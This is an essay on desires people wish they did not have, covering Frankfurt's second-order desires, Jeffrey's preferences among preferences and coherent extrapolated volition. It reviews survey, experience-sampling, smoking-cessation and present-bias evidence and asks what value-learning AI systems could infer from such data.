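# Desires people want to be rid of: the evidence, and what AI systems could learn from it

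## What it means to want to be rid of a desire

People sometimes have desires they would prefer not to have. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that she didn't want one. The first desire is for the cigarette, and the second is about the first. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have all written about people in her position. Designers of AI systems now have a practical reason to care about her, because a system that learns what people want from what they do will detect that she smokes but not that she wishes she didn't want to.

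### Desires about desires

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson, 1982). A first-order desire is a desire for a thing or an act, such as wanting a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. Frankfurt deliberately uses "want" loosely. In his sense, someone can want a thing without feeling anything in particular, without knowing that she wants it, or while wanting something else much more.

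Frankfurt calls the desire that moves a person to act her will. Suppose a physician who treats drug addicts wants to desire the drug so that he can understand what his patients go through. He doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly lock the cabinet before the desire arrives. His wish to have the desire is a second-order desire, but he doesn't want the desire for the drug to move him to act. A person has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will.

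Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three addicts who share the same physiological condition and all take the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and his second-order volition is that the desire to refrain should prevail, but it never does. The willing addict is "altogether delighted with his condition", and if the craving began to fade he would take steps to revive it. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no second-order volitions. He may reason carefully about how to get the drug, and may even feel some desire not to take it, but he has no view about which desire should prevail.

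This account does not distinguish wanting not to act on a desire from wanting to be rid of it. The unwilling addict wants the desire to refrain to determine what they do, and that could happen while the craving stayed at full strength. Most people who want one of these things probably want the other too. An unwanted desire here means a first-order desire that its owner would prefer not to have.

The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey put a related thought into the language of preference in "Preference among Preferences" (1974). The things a person ranks, on the view Jeffrey also defended in *Frameworks for preference* (1974), are propositions about a world that includes the person. "I smoke" can therefore stand in her ranking, and so can "I prefer smoking to abstaining". Write S for smoking, A for abstaining, and ≻ for "ranks above". The smoker's position is then:

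S ≻ A, and (A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A)

The smoker prefers smoking to abstaining, but she would rather be someone who prefers abstaining. These preferences do not contradict each other, because the first compares acts and the second compares states of her own mind. Jeffrey's version is comparative, so it too could come true without the craving disappearing. She would only need to care more about something else.

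Economists have borrowed the idea of a preference about preferences and sometimes changed its meaning. In the model in *Preference over preferences*, to prefer a preference means to prefer *behaving as if* one held it. By that definition, a smoker who wants to be rid of her desire for cigarettes gets what she wants if she turns them down all evening, even though she still craves one the whole time.

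### What the wish is easily mistaken for

We can ask whether a smoker would take a pill that removes her craving and does nothing else. It would leave her money, health and friends as they were, and she could still smoke if she liked. The question is artificial, and she might refuse because she distrusts pills, but it helps separate the wish to be rid of a desire from several states that usually accompany it.

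Wanting to stop an act is different from wanting to be rid of the desire for it. A smoker who is saving for a long trip may decide to give up cigarettes until she has the money. She decides without a struggle, sees nothing wrong with smoking, doesn't regret having smoked, and is rather fond of the craving, which she expects to indulge again in the spring. She would not take a pill that removed it. Another smoker enjoys one cigarette after dinner and means to keep having it, but is sick of wanting one in meetings and on trains. She would like to lose most of the desire and keep the act. Confusing these two wants is the mistake with the largest consequences, because acts leave records (a purchase, a cancelled subscription, a day without smoking) and desires mostly do not.

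Judging that one ought to stop is also different from wanting to be rid of the desire. Many people agree with their doctor that they ought not to smoke, but the agreement changes neither what they want nor what they want to want. *Stanovich on CEV*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, raises the problem of telling a real preference for preferring not to smoke from the belief that it is good to think smoking bad, since the two can sound identical to others. People can also want to be rid of a desire without judging that they ought to be. Frankfurt notes that second-order volitions need not express a moral stance, and that people may form them capriciously. A smoker might want the craving gone simply because it spoils long films.

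Regret is about past actions, so it differs from wanting to be rid of a desire. A smoker can regret the cigarette that set off the alarm and woke the baby without minding that she likes cigarettes in general. A woman who quit ten years ago may regret two decades of smoking but no longer have any craving to be rid of. And someone who has just noticed the first signs of a habit can wish it away before she has done anything worth regretting.

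Feeling torn does not prove that someone wants to be rid of a desire, though it is perhaps the most tempting of these signs to treat as proof. A smoker may dither when it is cold outside because she wants a cigarette but also wants to stay by the fire. She doesn't mind having either desire and would like to satisfy both. Frankfurt's wanton is a purer case, since he can be pulled in two directions and not care which way he goes. People can also want to be rid of a desire without feeling torn. A smoker who gave up fighting years ago may light up every evening with no inner conflict, and still take the pill as soon as someone offered it.

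### Learning what people value

Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, statements or feedback, so that an AI system can act on it. The learner starts with several possible accounts of what a person cares about, predicts how she would behave if each were true, and gives more weight to the accounts that fit what she did. Most of the risk is in the prediction step, because it depends on an assumption about how values and behaviour connect. If that assumption is wrong, more data will only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

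The simplest assumption is that people's choices show what they want, which economists call revealed preference. Choices are useful evidence because they can be observed, people give something up to make them, and the observer doesn't have to decide what is good for anybody. If a smoker buys a packet of cigarettes every morning, a system that learns from her choices will infer that she values the packet more than anything else the money would buy, and it will predict tomorrow's purchase fairly well.

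A problem arises when the same number is also used as a guide to helping her. According to the entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people's choices also reflect their concern for others, their ideas of justice and their commitments to traditions, so it does not seem possible to tie preference tightly to both choice and welfare. Jeffrey proposed a looser link between preference and choice. In *Frameworks for preference* he held that the option a person chooses ought to be among the highest in her ranking of those she believes are open to her, so inferring her preferences from her choices already depends on what she believes.

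Frankfurt's addicts are a harder case because no false belief is involved. They all take the drug, so a learner that saw only a log of doses would assign them all the same values. It would supply the drug as readily to the man struggling to get free as to the man delighted with his addiction. The differences between them show up in the unwilling addict's attempts to change himself and in what the willing addict would do if his craving faded, though it may never fade.

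For reasons like these, some writers want a system to follow what people would endorse on reflection, meaning what they would approve of after informed and unhurried thought. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is an early statement of this view, written with a far more powerful AI in mind than any that then existed. In its opening example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

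The smoker doesn't seem to be like Fred, because she knows what is in the packet. Yudkowsky's definition still covers her, since it corrects for more than missing facts. It says a system should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be, and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes agree. He writes that "we may want things we don't want to want" and gives the example of Fred, who has now decided to kill a man named Steve. Fred gives a high-minded reason, but in fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes one day to be free of hatred altogether. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. He adds that the system should count only those desires a person would want it to count, which is very close to asking the smoker whether she wants her craving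 counted.

Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues that programming a machine with one particular moral theory would immediately run into philosophical and ethical difficulties, so it would be better to build a system that discovers what goals people would want on reflection. The proposal was never close to something an engineer could build. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered his text obsolete almost as soon as it was published, and different people's values might not converge. The part of the proposal relevant to the smoker concerns a single person, and Yudkowsky was cautious there. He thought a human helper should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that.

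### The argument for giving unwanted desires less weight

Put together, these ideas suggest a line of reasoning about what a value learner should do with the smoker's craving:

1. Some observable evidence shows that a person wishes to be without a desire.
2. That wish is what the person would endorse on reflection.
3. A learner can recover the wish from data.

So the learner should give the desire less weight.

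"Less" means less than the smoker's choices alone would suggest, but it doesn't specify how much less. In his own essay, Watson contrasts a man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him with a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. The first man sees some value in sex but more in celibacy, while the second gives his inclinations no weight at all. A learner that followed each man's own view would therefore give the first man's desire little weight and the second man's none. The conclusion is also about the desire rather than the act, so a system could stop treating the smoker's craving as a goal and stop steering her toward cigarettes, but still tell her where the nearest shop is when she asks.

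The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that a learner should serve what people endorse on reflection. Anyone who thinks a system should simply do as it is told will reject the argument for that reason, whatever the evidence.

The claim that observable evidence shows a person wants to be rid of a desire would fail if all such evidence turned out to show something related instead. An attempt to quit may show only that a person wants to stop the act, and a confession may show only what she thinks she ought to say. Heyman (2017) rejects the idea that self-destructive behaviour is necessarily a sign of compulsion, and gives the example of Agamemnon, who wrecked his own campaign at Troy by demanding Achilles' captive. Harm also doesn't establish that a person wants to be rid of the desire that led to it, since Agamemnon seems to have been quite content with his. People can also be wrong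 about their own desires, and Frankfurt allows as much room for self-deception about second-order desires as about first-order ones.

Even a sincere wish to be rid of a desire might not survive reflection. The man who blames the devil for his inclinations sincerely wants to be rid of them, but his wish depends on that belief, and if he gave up the belief he might no longer mind having the inclinations. *Stanovich on CEV* quotes a warning from the psychologist Keith Stanovich that nothing in Frankfurt's scheme protects higher-order judgements from ideas that damage the people who hold them. Stanovich compares a person revising her own desires to a sailor repairing a boat at sea, who has to stand on some planks while replacing others and may be standing on a rotten one. Watson makes the more basic objection that a second-order desire is just another desire and has no special authority. Reflection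 may also give no stable answer, and the smoker may go back and forth for as long as she thinks about it.

The claim about recovery can fail even when the other two hold. A wish may be real and considered but leave no trace in the data a system sees, or leave a trace that people with different wishes could also have left, as with the log of doses. The system may then keep satisfying a craving that the smoker wants to be rid of, or quietly work against a pleasure that she has thought about and decided to keep.

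## What people say about the desires they would rather not have

The argument for giving unwanted desires less weight begins with the claim that some observable evidence shows a person wants to be rid of a desire. The simplest way to get such evidence is to ask her. Researchers have seldom asked exactly this question, but some have asked similar ones. Social psychologists ask people what attitudes they would like to have. Other psychologists ask people several times a day what they want at that moment and whether it gets in the way of anything. Government surveys ask smokers whether they want to quit.

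### The attitudes people would like to have

The psychologist Kenneth DeMarree and his collaborators, who quote Frankfurt's essay, measure something close to a second-order desire. They tell participants that people's attitudes sometimes differ from the ones they would ideally like to have or feel they should have. Participants then rate, on separate nine-point scales, how much they favour something (the actual attitude), how much they would like to favour it (the ideal attitude) and how much they feel they should favour it (the ought attitude).

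In *Wanting other attitudes*, DeMarree, Wheeler and colleagues (2014) had 105 students at Ohio State University rate ten topics on these scales, including abortion, the Iraq war, Walmart, exercise and the students themselves. They averaged the ideal and ought answers into a single "desired" attitude, which differed from the actual attitude in 53% of cases. The average gap was about one point.

In a later summary, the group reports that 29% of participants wanted a different attitude toward exercise and 66% wanted a different attitude toward themselves. Nearly all of them wanted to like exercise or themselves *more*, so neither figure measures how common unwanted desires are. The exercise figure is also unstable. It comes from a sample of 135 Stanford students and staff, 39 of whom wanted a different attitude, but half of another 133 Stanford students did when asked the same question. Someone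 who wishes she enjoyed running has a second-order desire, but it is a desire to gain a desire. An AI system learning her preferences would be wrong to treat that wish as a reason to give any of her existing desires less weight.

Wanting to favour something less is closer to wanting to be rid of a desire, and it was rarer than wanting to favour it more. In the ten-topic study, it accounted for about 30% of the gaps between actual and desired attitudes, or roughly 16% of all answers. Hardly anyone wanted to like exercise less, but about 38% of the students wanted a less favourable attitude to Walmart than the one they had.

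McDonald's makes a better test because it sells something people crave. In *On the pursuit of desired attitudes*, DeMarree, Clark and colleagues (2017) asked 112 Ohio State undergraduates for their three attitudes to McDonald's, then how likely they were to eat there in the next month and how many meals they expected to have there. The ideal attitude differed from the actual one for 69 students, and 46 of them, about two in five of all the students asked, wanted to like McDonald's less.

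The ideal attitudes also predicted what the students meant to do. Among students who favoured McDonald's equally and felt the same obligation about it, those who wished they favoured it less planned fewer meals there, on average about half a meal a month fewer for each point on the ideal scale.

Ought attitudes showed the opposite pattern. Among students with the same actual and ideal attitudes, those who felt they *should* have a less favourable view of McDonald's planned to eat there slightly more. DeMarree and colleagues had not expected this and suggest that the students may have been reacting against what they thought society expected of them.

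On its own, a favourable ought attitude went with a slightly higher likelihood of eating there. The reversal appeared only after the researchers adjusted for actual and ideal attitudes. It did not reappear in a second experiment, which measured students' interest in reading articles about the ten topics. There, ought attitudes had no reliable effect in either direction after the same adjustment, so they did not have the effect that ideal attitudes had in either experiment.

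This matters for any survey that asks what people "should" want. Suppose two people both say they should want less fast food, one because she is tired of wanting it and the other because it seems the expected answer. The first probably plans to eat less of it, and the second may not. Pooling their answers can hide what each intends to do. When DeMarree and colleagues averaged ideal and ought attitudes to McDonald's, the average no longer reliably predicted intentions. An AI system trained on "should" answers could work against a desire that the person doesn't mind having.

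Leaving out the word "should" only partly helps. In the 2014 paper, DeMarree and colleagues asked 107 students about capital punishment, including a plain question about the attitude they wanted. Ideal attitudes best predicted answers to that question, with a weight of 0.63, but ought attitudes still had a weight of 0.28. When asked what attitude they would like to have, people seem to answer partly with the attitude they think they should have.

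A more basic difficulty is that an attitude is not a desire. The McDonald's scale ran from "strongly opposed" to "strongly support", and a student could wish she supported the company less because of how it treats its staff, without having any view about her appetite for its chips. The scale could also miss an unwanted desire, which would be a worse error. Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates the drug, so he might well mark "strongly opposed" for his actual, ideal and ought attitudes. His answers would then show no gap, even though he is the clearest case of an unwanted desire in the literature.

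The way the question is asked affects the answers too. The 105 students who rated ten topics also answered in a second format, in which they first gave their attitude and then said whether they wanted a different one. Answers in the two formats did not agree well, and those in the second did not predict which articles the students wanted to read. DeMarree and colleagues noticed that the attitude students gave first in the second format reflected their ideal attitude as well as their actual one. Apparently, some people who are asked how they feel about something answer partly with how they would like to feel, so the attitude meant to serve as a baseline already includes part of the wish.

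A person may state a wish clearly without pursuing it. DeMarree and colleagues asked 163 students how committed they were to the attitude they wanted to have toward the death penalty, and later had them judge two pieces of research with opposite conclusions. Strongly committed students rated the research that suited their desired attitude as more credible, but among those with little commitment, the desired attitude made no difference to the ratings.

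People can sometimes talk themselves into the attitude they want. Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues (2023), in *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change*, had students read an interview with an invented politician, told them whether her politics matched their own, and asked how they would like to feel about her. The students then thought over what they already knew about her, and their attitudes moved towards the ones they wanted without any new information. But an opinion of a stranger, formed a few minutes earlier, is much easier to shift than a craving. University at Buffalo's *Motivated Attitude Change* acknowledges that gaps between actual and desired attitudes often persist.

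These wishes can be easy to create. DeMarree and colleagues told some of 90 people recruited online that those who shared their view of a junk food tax tended to be independent thinkers who managed their lives well. They told the others the same about people who held a different view. The gap between actual and desired attitudes averaged 0.6 points in the first group and 1.6 in the second. Even if everyone in the second group answered honestly, their answers would be poor evidence of what they would want after unhurried thought, because a few sentences of invented praise had helped produce them.

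### Desires as they happen

A questionnaire asks people about their desires in general, usually at a desk, and that setting probably affects their answers. *Abstractness leads people to base their behavioral intentions on desired attitudes* reports that desired attitudes influenced people's intentions more when they were thinking abstractly than when they were thinking concretely. Experience sampling partly avoids this problem by asking people at random moments what they want right then.

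The best-known study of this kind, *Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012), followed 205 adults in and around the German city of Würzburg for a week. Their average age was 25, and nearly three quarters were university students. Each carried a BlackBerry that signalled them seven times a day. At each signal, they reported whether they had a desire or had just had one, how strong it was, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it at least to some extent. They also rated how much it conflicted with their personal goals, from 0 to 4. They answered 92% of the signals and reported 7,827 desires.

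People rated 53% of these desires as not conflicting with any goal, and only 9% as highly conflicting. They tried to resist 42% of them. They acted on 17% of the desires they resisted and 70% of those they didn't. The correlation between how strong a desire was and how much it conflicted with other goals was almost exactly zero, so a learner could not identify the conflicting desires by their strength.

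Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, broke the same reports down by type of desire. Desires for sleep and leisure conflicted most with people's goals, followed by desires for spending, sport, media and tobacco. Desires for non-alcoholic drinks conflicted least. People failed most often at resisting media, acting on 42% of the media desires they tried to resist. They were also bad at resisting the desire to work, but fairly good at resisting desires for sex, spending and sport. Desires for tobacco and alcohol were the weakest on average.

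A desire can conflict with a person's goals without being one she wants to be rid of. Hofmann and colleagues define conflict as the perception that there is some reason not to *enact* the desire, so their question was about acting on a desire, not having it. Sleep, for example, is near the top of the list of conflicted desires. A student who wants a nap the day before an exam has a desire that conflicts badly with her goals, but she almost certainly doesn't wish to stop wanting sleep altogether, only to want it later.

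Of the 7,573 conflicting goals in the reports, 29% concerned the use of time and 28% concerned achievement, mostly at university. The goals most like those of Frankfurt's unwilling addict were ending a dependence (155 mentions) and remaining abstinent (138), which together made up about 4% of the total. Even some of the people who named those two goals may have wanted only to stop acting on the desire, and some of the others may have wanted to be rid of a desire that they recorded as a waste of time. Still, these figures are further evidence that it would be a large mistake to take the 47% of desires with some conflict as an estimate of how many desires people would rather not have.

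Conflict ratings also depend on who gives them. Perfectionists reported more conflict than other people, and people with a strong sense of entitlement reported less. Hofmann and colleagues had 69 outsiders judge how problematic each type of desire would be for an average person. By that measure, the entitled participants had, if anything, slightly more problematic desires. Women reported more conflict than men, although the outsiders' ratings suggested that women's desires were less problematic. A low conflict rating may therefore mean that a person has no problematic desires, or that the person rarely objects to the desires they have.

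Reporting little conflict over desires may also mean that a person has arranged her life to avoid temptation. People who scored high on self-control in the Würzburg study had weaker desires, felt less conflict about them and tried to resist them less often. Wenzel et al. (2026), in *Beyond resistance*, draw on this and similar work to argue against the view that such people are unusually disciplined at resisting desires. Someone who keeps no cigarettes in the house because she can't stand craving them might report a peaceful week. The week would be peaceful because she wanted to be rid of the craving, but the data would not show that wish.

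More recent studies have used the same method to study mostly the same question. Dück, Overmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, prompted 236 people eight times a day for a week. Participants reported a desire at 72% of the prompts, said that 40% of those desires conflicted with a personal goal, and acted on 56% of the conflicting ones. The 56% is not directly comparable to the 17% from Würzburg, because it includes conflicting desires that people may have made no effort to resist, while the Würzburg figure covers only desires that people had tried to resist.

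Many self-control conflicts do not involve an unwelcome desire. In a pilot study for *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts*, Wenzel, Bürgler and colleagues (2023) asked 190 people to reconstruct the previous day and describe any self-control conflicts. Of the 508 conflicts they described, 41% were about starting something they didn't feel like doing, 21% were about keeping going, and only 25% were about resisting a temptation. A person who can't get off the sofa to exercise may not mind wanting to rest. She lacks the desire to exercise, much like the Stanford students who wanted to like exercise more.

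The most open-ended of these datasets comes from a phone app called Qwantify, which ran from 2016 to 2018. *The Qwantify app dataset* (Wilson-Mendenhall, Condon and colleagues, 2022) describes responses from 620 people, who typed in whatever they wanted most at that moment instead of choosing from a list. About 14% of the people who signed up said they had a current addiction, so the data should contain many desires that people disliked having. Participants rated how intense the wanting was, how they hoped to feel, and whether they felt guilty, stressed or lonely, among other things. No question covered whether they would rather not have had the desire. The guilt rating comes closest, but a person can feel guilty about something unrelated to the desire.

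### Wanting to quit

Surveys of smokers look more promising, because many smokers do seem to want to quit. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues (2024), in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, used the 2022 round of a large US household survey to estimate that 28.8 million American adults smoked and that 67.7% of them wanted to quit. In the past year, 53.3% had tried, meaning that they had stopped for more than a day in an attempt to quit or had succeeded in quitting. Only 8.8% had recently succeeded, which required at least six months without smoking.

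People who say that smokers smoke against their will often have in mind the gap between 67.7% and 8.8%. That gap does show that smokers' choices are a poor guide to what they say they want. But smokers were asked whether they wanted to stop smoking completely, which is about the act rather than the craving. A smoker who wants to quit to save for a trip would say yes, even if she is fond of her craving. Another would say no because she wants to keep her cigarette after dinner, though she would like to lose the craving during meetings. A learner that used these answers to find unwanted desires would be wrong about both smokers.

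The share of people who want to quit smoking also differs from the share who have tried. Among smokers aged 18 to 24, about 57% wanted to quit, but 74% had tried in the past year. These figures cannot be compared exactly, because the second includes people who had already succeeded and the estimates for this age group are rough. Some of the young people may also have tried, failed and stopped wanting to quit. Among those aged 45 to 64, more wanted to quit (70%) than had tried (48%).

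The Norwegian researchers Lund and Saebo (2024) think the estimate that about 70% of smokers want to quit is too high. In *Challenges in legitimizing further measures against smoking in jurisdictions with robust infrastructure*, they argue that such estimates rest on single questions, often with only yes or no answers. When a survey does offer a scale, analysts sometimes count people in the middle as wanting to quit. A smoker who vaguely thinks she might stop one day then counts the same as one who is desperate to.

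Their alternative is an index that combines how much a smoker wants to quit, whether she expects to be smoking in the future, whether she has a plan to quit, and whether she has tried before. On this index, 24% of Norwegian smokers had very low interest in quitting, 24% had low interest, a fifth were in the middle, 20% had high interest, and 13% had very high interest. So about a third clearly wanted to quit, and nearly half mostly did not. Counting the middle group among those who want to quit would raise their share from a third to just over half.

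The criticism of yes/no questions seems right, but the index is also biased. Only one of its four parts measures the wish to quit. The others measure expectations, plans and past behaviour, and a smoker who has lost hope of quitting will score low on at least two of them. She may have fought her craving for years, concluded that she will always smoke, and still be ready to take a pill that removed the craving. The index would place her too close to smokers who are content to smoke. The questions also can't explain the whole difference between 68% and 33%, since the two figures describe different countries and about half of Norwegian smokers smoke only occasionally.

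Lund and Saebo also estimate that 15% of current smokers in Norway are addicted in a strict sense: they smoke every day, recognise that it may harm them, and carry on despite a strong desire to stop. They question how far governments may go in restricting smoking for smokers' own good, so a lower figure helps their case, just as a higher one helps campaigners for tougher rules. A value learner, like a government, would be wrong about a great many smokers if it assumed that they all wanted to be free of the habit.

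### Asking about the mind itself

A person's plain statement that she wishes she didn't have a certain craving is good evidence for the first premise of the argument. She could be mistaken or trying to make a good impression, but nobody else is better placed to say. According to the McDonald's study, such answers can also predict what people plan to do. Self-reports have not established how common these wishes are among everyday desires, because the large surveys cover goals and acts. A researcher could find out by adding one question to an experience-sampling study: "Whatever you decide to do about this desire, would you rather not have it?"

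In four studies, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve various mental and social abilities (*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, 2008). People were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as memory. The reluctance about fundamental traits disappeared when an advertising slogan presented the drug as enabling people to be who they really were rather than as enhancing them.

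These drugs would have strengthened an ability, while the smoker's imaginary pill would remove a desire, so the results may not carry over. But they suggest a problem with using the pill as a test. A smoker who has lit up with her friends every evening since she was sixteen may complain about the craving constantly and still turn the pill down, because the craving feels like part of her. She might take it if someone told her that it would let her be herself again.

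## Preferences that reverse with time, hunger or the way a question is put

Surveys only work if people know which of their desires they object to and are willing to say so. Another approach is to look for people whose preferences reverse. Suppose a man choosing between an apple and a Mars bar orders the apple for next Tuesday, but takes the Mars bar when Tuesday comes. He may wish he didn't want the Mars bar, but the reversal alone doesn't show that.

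Economists and psychologists use the term "preference reversal" for several different things. People may change how they rank options because time has passed, because they have become hungry, or because someone has asked the question differently. A value learner should draw different conclusions from each.

### A gym visit, planned and skipped

Economists usually assume that people discount the future, meaning that they care less about a cost or benefit the longer they have to wait for it. In the traditional model, each day of delay shrinks its value by the same factor, δ (delta), which is at most 1. If u₀ is the pleasure or pain a person gets today, u₁ what she gets tomorrow, and so on, then the whole stream is worth this much to her today:

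U₀ = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

This is exponential discounting. A person with a low δ is impatient, but she never changes her mind merely because time passes. Bringing two options a week closer multiplies both their values by the same number, so she still prefers the same one. Cheung (2024) points out in *Time Preference* that this kind of impatience does not predict that people will give in to temptation. For example, an impatient woman who never goes to the gym wouldn't have planned to go.

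The quasi-hyperbolic model adds a second number, β (beta), for present focus, which many economists call present bias:

U₀ = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The formula applies the extra discount β once to every delayed reward, however long the delay. Delaying a reward from day five to day six multiplies its value by δ, but delaying it from today to tomorrow multiplies its value by βδ. If β is 1, the formula reduces to the exponential one. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Measuring time preference*, credit the version with β to Phelps and Pollak in 1968 and Laibson in 1997.

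Suppose a woman values the effort of a gym visit at $7 and the later benefit to her health at $10, and her β is 0.6 and her δ is 1. A week ahead, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so the visit is worth 0.6 × (10 − 7) = 1.8 to her, and she plans to go. On the day, the effort is immediate, so β no longer shrinks it. The visit is now worth 0.6 × 10 − 7 = −1, and she stays at home, though she has learned nothing new about the gym or her health. With a β of 1, the visit would have been worth 3 on both dates. With a β of 0.6, she will plan and then skip any visit with the same benefit if she values the effort at between $6 and $10.

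A cigarette works the other way round, because the pleasure comes first and the harm later. If a smoker values the pleasure at $7 and the harm at $10, then a week ahead she discounts both, and the cigarette is worth 0.6 × (7 − 10) = −1.8 dollars to her. When she has the packet in her hand, she discounts only the harm, and the cigarette is worth 7 − 0.6 × 10 = 1 dollar.

Economists describe people as sophisticated or naive according to how far they foresee their own present focus. A completely naive gym-goer expects her β to be 1 on the day, so she forecasts that the visit will be worth 10 − 7 = 3 to her and is sure she will go. A completely sophisticated one correctly expects 0.6, forecasts −1, and knows that she won't go. Someone in between, who expects 0.8, knows that she has a problem, but she forecasts 0.8 × 10 − 7 = 1 and also wrongly expects to go. She would foresee skipping the visit,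 and so have a reason to restrict her later choices, only if she expected a β below 0.7.

The formula does not represent how she feels about her reluctance. She might have a β of 0.6 and be content to dislike exercise. In Jeffrey's terms, her ranking of going and staying reverses between the two dates, but the model does not include a ranking of her own preferences.

### Snacks, groceries and chores

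For *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 people at banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam, without telling them they were in an experiment. Each person chose an apple, a banana, a chocolate bar, crisps or nuts to receive a week later. When the researchers came back, they said they didn't know what anyone had picked and let everybody choose again.

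About half of the advance choices were for fruit. On the day, roughly 70 of the 100 or so people who had picked fruit switched to junk food, while only about 5 of the others switched to fruit. Many people felt they should stick to their original choice, and the researchers reminded them they could have anything they liked. The reminder may have encouraged switching, but it doesn't explain why almost all the switching was in one direction.

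*Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2020), a larger study of 389 shoppers in poor neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, found reversals that were common but less dramatic. The shoppers filled a $10 basket from a list of ten fruits and vegetables and ten sweets and salty snacks. A week later, the person delivering the basket surprised them with the chance to swap up to four items. On at least one such occasion, 46% of the shoppers swapped something.

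Of the 203 baskets that changed, 96 ended up with a smaller share of fruit and vegetables, 16 with a larger share and 91 with the same share. So fewer than half of these reversals look like giving in to temptation. Across all baskets, including the unchanged ones, the swaps removed an average of about a fifth of a fruit or vegetable item and added 59 calories. An AI system that counted every swap as a lapse would wrongly attribute weak will to many people who had only exchanged one vegetable for another.

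The result may also depend on whether the researcher measures the healthiness of single dishes or whole meals. In *Present Bias in Choices over Food and Money* (Danzer and Zeidler, 2024), 73 students at a Bavarian college canteen chose lunches from the full menu for the same day and for a week later. Their same-day choices included less healthy main dishes but healthier desserts than their advance choices. These differences roughly cancelled out, and the healthiness of whole meals did not differ reliably. A learner trained only on the main dishes would have concluded that these students kept breaking their diets.

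*Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) studied when people choose to do unpleasant work. The researchers recruited 102 people at Berkeley to transcribe blurry Greek letters and play bits of Tetris over several weeks, with a $100 bonus for finishing. Participants divided these tasks between two dates a week apart, once a week before the first date and again when it arrived. They knew that a computer would pick one of their decisions for them to carry out. The 80 people in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.59 tasks to the earlier date when choosing in advance, but only 24.12 when choosing on the day. This implies a β of about 0.89.

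The same people also divided money between dates and showed hardly any present focus, with a β between 0.97 and 0.99. One reason may be that people can save $20 they receive today and spend it later, but they can't do the same with a game of Tetris. Cheung warns that experiments can also overstate present focus for money if people trust an immediate payment more than a promised one. *Working over Time* (2015), the published version of the study, reports the same contrast between work and money.

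Individual participants varied a good deal around these averages. Augenblick and colleagues estimated that 56% were present-focused about work, while 29% took on more work on the day than they had planned. A person's β for work was also almost unrelated to her β for money, so a system that had observed how someone manages her savings would know very little about whether she puts off chores.

*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, by Cheung, Tymula and Wang, combines 86 studies and is the best summary of this research. They estimate β at 0.94 for money, after correcting for selective reporting, and 0.75 for everything else. Present focus was weaker for effort than for other non-monetary rewards, such as things people consume. With a β of 0.75, the visit to the gym would be worth 0.75 × 10 − 7 = 0.5 on the day, so the woman would go. Someone with an average β will still abandon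 some plans, but only those whose downside is at least three quarters as large as the benefit.

These averages may not hold everywhere. An earlier study by the same three economists, *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, found strong present focus for both money and food among 697 Chinese high school students from low-income families, and the two measures were moderately correlated. The usual experimental method may also make β look closer to 1 than it is. Experimenters often carry out only one of a participant's many choices, picked at random, so even an "immediate" choice may never take effect. Reddinger (2025) asked workers to divide tasks between two weeks and found much stronger present focus when the choice was certain to be carried out.

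People partly foresee these reversals. In a three-day experiment, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026, *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*) found that participants agreed to about 4.2 more tasks when the work was for a later day rather than the same day. The participants had predicted a difference of about 3.1. Their present-bias parameter for effort, β, was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the estimation method, while the β they expected was between 0.80 and 0.88. Most of them therefore knew they were present-biased but underestimated how much.

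### Choosing while hungry

People also choose differently when they are hungry, even if the delay is the same. Psychologists call hunger, fear, fatigue and sexual arousal "hot" states, and a calm or well-fed state "cold". Someone in one state has trouble imagining what she will want in the other. The psychologist George Loewenstein and his colleagues call this the hot-cold empathy gap. For example, after a huge dinner people may swear they will skip breakfast, and then eat it as usual.

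Read and van Leeuwen varied hunger in their snack study by approaching half of the workers just after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry. They also told each worker which of those two times the snack would arrive the following week, which made four groups of 50. The figures in the last column of the table are approximate, calculated from the share of each group that switched.

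| When choosing in advance | When the snack arrived | Chose junk food in advance | Chose junk food on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Not hungry | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Not hungry | 44% | 82% |
| Not hungry | Not hungry | 26% | 70% |

People did allow for how hungry they would be. Among those who chose just after lunch, 56% wanted junk food for a hungry afternoon but only 26% wanted it for another time just after lunch. But how hungry people were when they chose also shifted the share wanting junk food by about 20 percentage points, even though it had nothing to do with how hungry they would be a week later. Hungry people ordered too much junk food for a time when they would be full, and full people ordered too little for a time when they would be hungry.

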